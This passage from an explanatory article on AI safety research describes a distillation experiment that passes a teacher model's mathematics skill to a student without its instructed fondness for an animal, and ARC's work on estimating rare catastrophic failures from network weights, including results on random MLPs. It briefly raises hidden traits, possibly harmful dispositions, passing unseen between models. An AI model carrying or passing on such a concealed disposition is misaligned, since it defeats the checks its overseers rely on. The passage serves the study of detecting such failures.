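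In a separate experiment, Prasanna and colleagues tried to transfer an ability from teacher to student without transferring a trait, as an alarm requires. The teacher was good at mathematics and had instructions to love a certain animal. A student trained once on 16,000 examples named that animal 34% of the time, while a student trained 16 times on 1,000 examples named it 2% of the time and did just as well at mathematics. They don't know why this works or whether it would work for a harmful disposition.

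### Estimating rare failures from the weights

All of these methods depend on a model's outputs. ARC, which uses surprise accounting to grade explanations of a network, wants to estimate the chance of a rare failure from the network's weights, without waiting for an example of the failure.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the possible gain. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is

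$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating this by waiting for catastrophes would take about $10^{18}$ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million in total. The estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

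ARC conjectures that, given a suitable description of a network's structure, some method can always estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling with the same amount of computation. The description could be as long as the network and just as hard for a person to read. The method must not rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs, that isn't grounds for estimating that it usually outputs 1 unless something in its structure explains why.

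*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for networks with random weights. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output can be calculated without running the ReLU, and is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4. Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer follow exact bell curves, so the method also tracks the variances, the correlations and some more complicated relationships between the units.

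In networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

Wu and colleagues also estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. They gave their method about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. With that much computation, sampling is less accurate than guessing a probability of zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. Their method's typical error was under 30% of the true probability even for events as rare as about one in 570,000.

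These results are for untrained networks whose inputs follow a known bell curve. Training creates structure that the method doesn't account for, and in 2025 ARC reported only partial progress on networks with one trained layer. ARC hopes to record this structure as training creates it. In 2026, it acknowledged that many of its ideas about how to do this were "half-baked" and that its researchers didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. They would also need to handle real inputs, such as people's requests to a chatbot, and define mathematically what counts as a catastrophe.

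The same approach could help compare a network with its distillate. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a larger random one. They used the weights to estimate the difference between the two networks' outputs, without running any samples. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary distillation. But if someone could reliably show that the average squared difference between two networks was at most $10^{-8}$, their outputs could differ by more than 0.1 on at most one input in a million. Nobody can yet do this for a large trained network.
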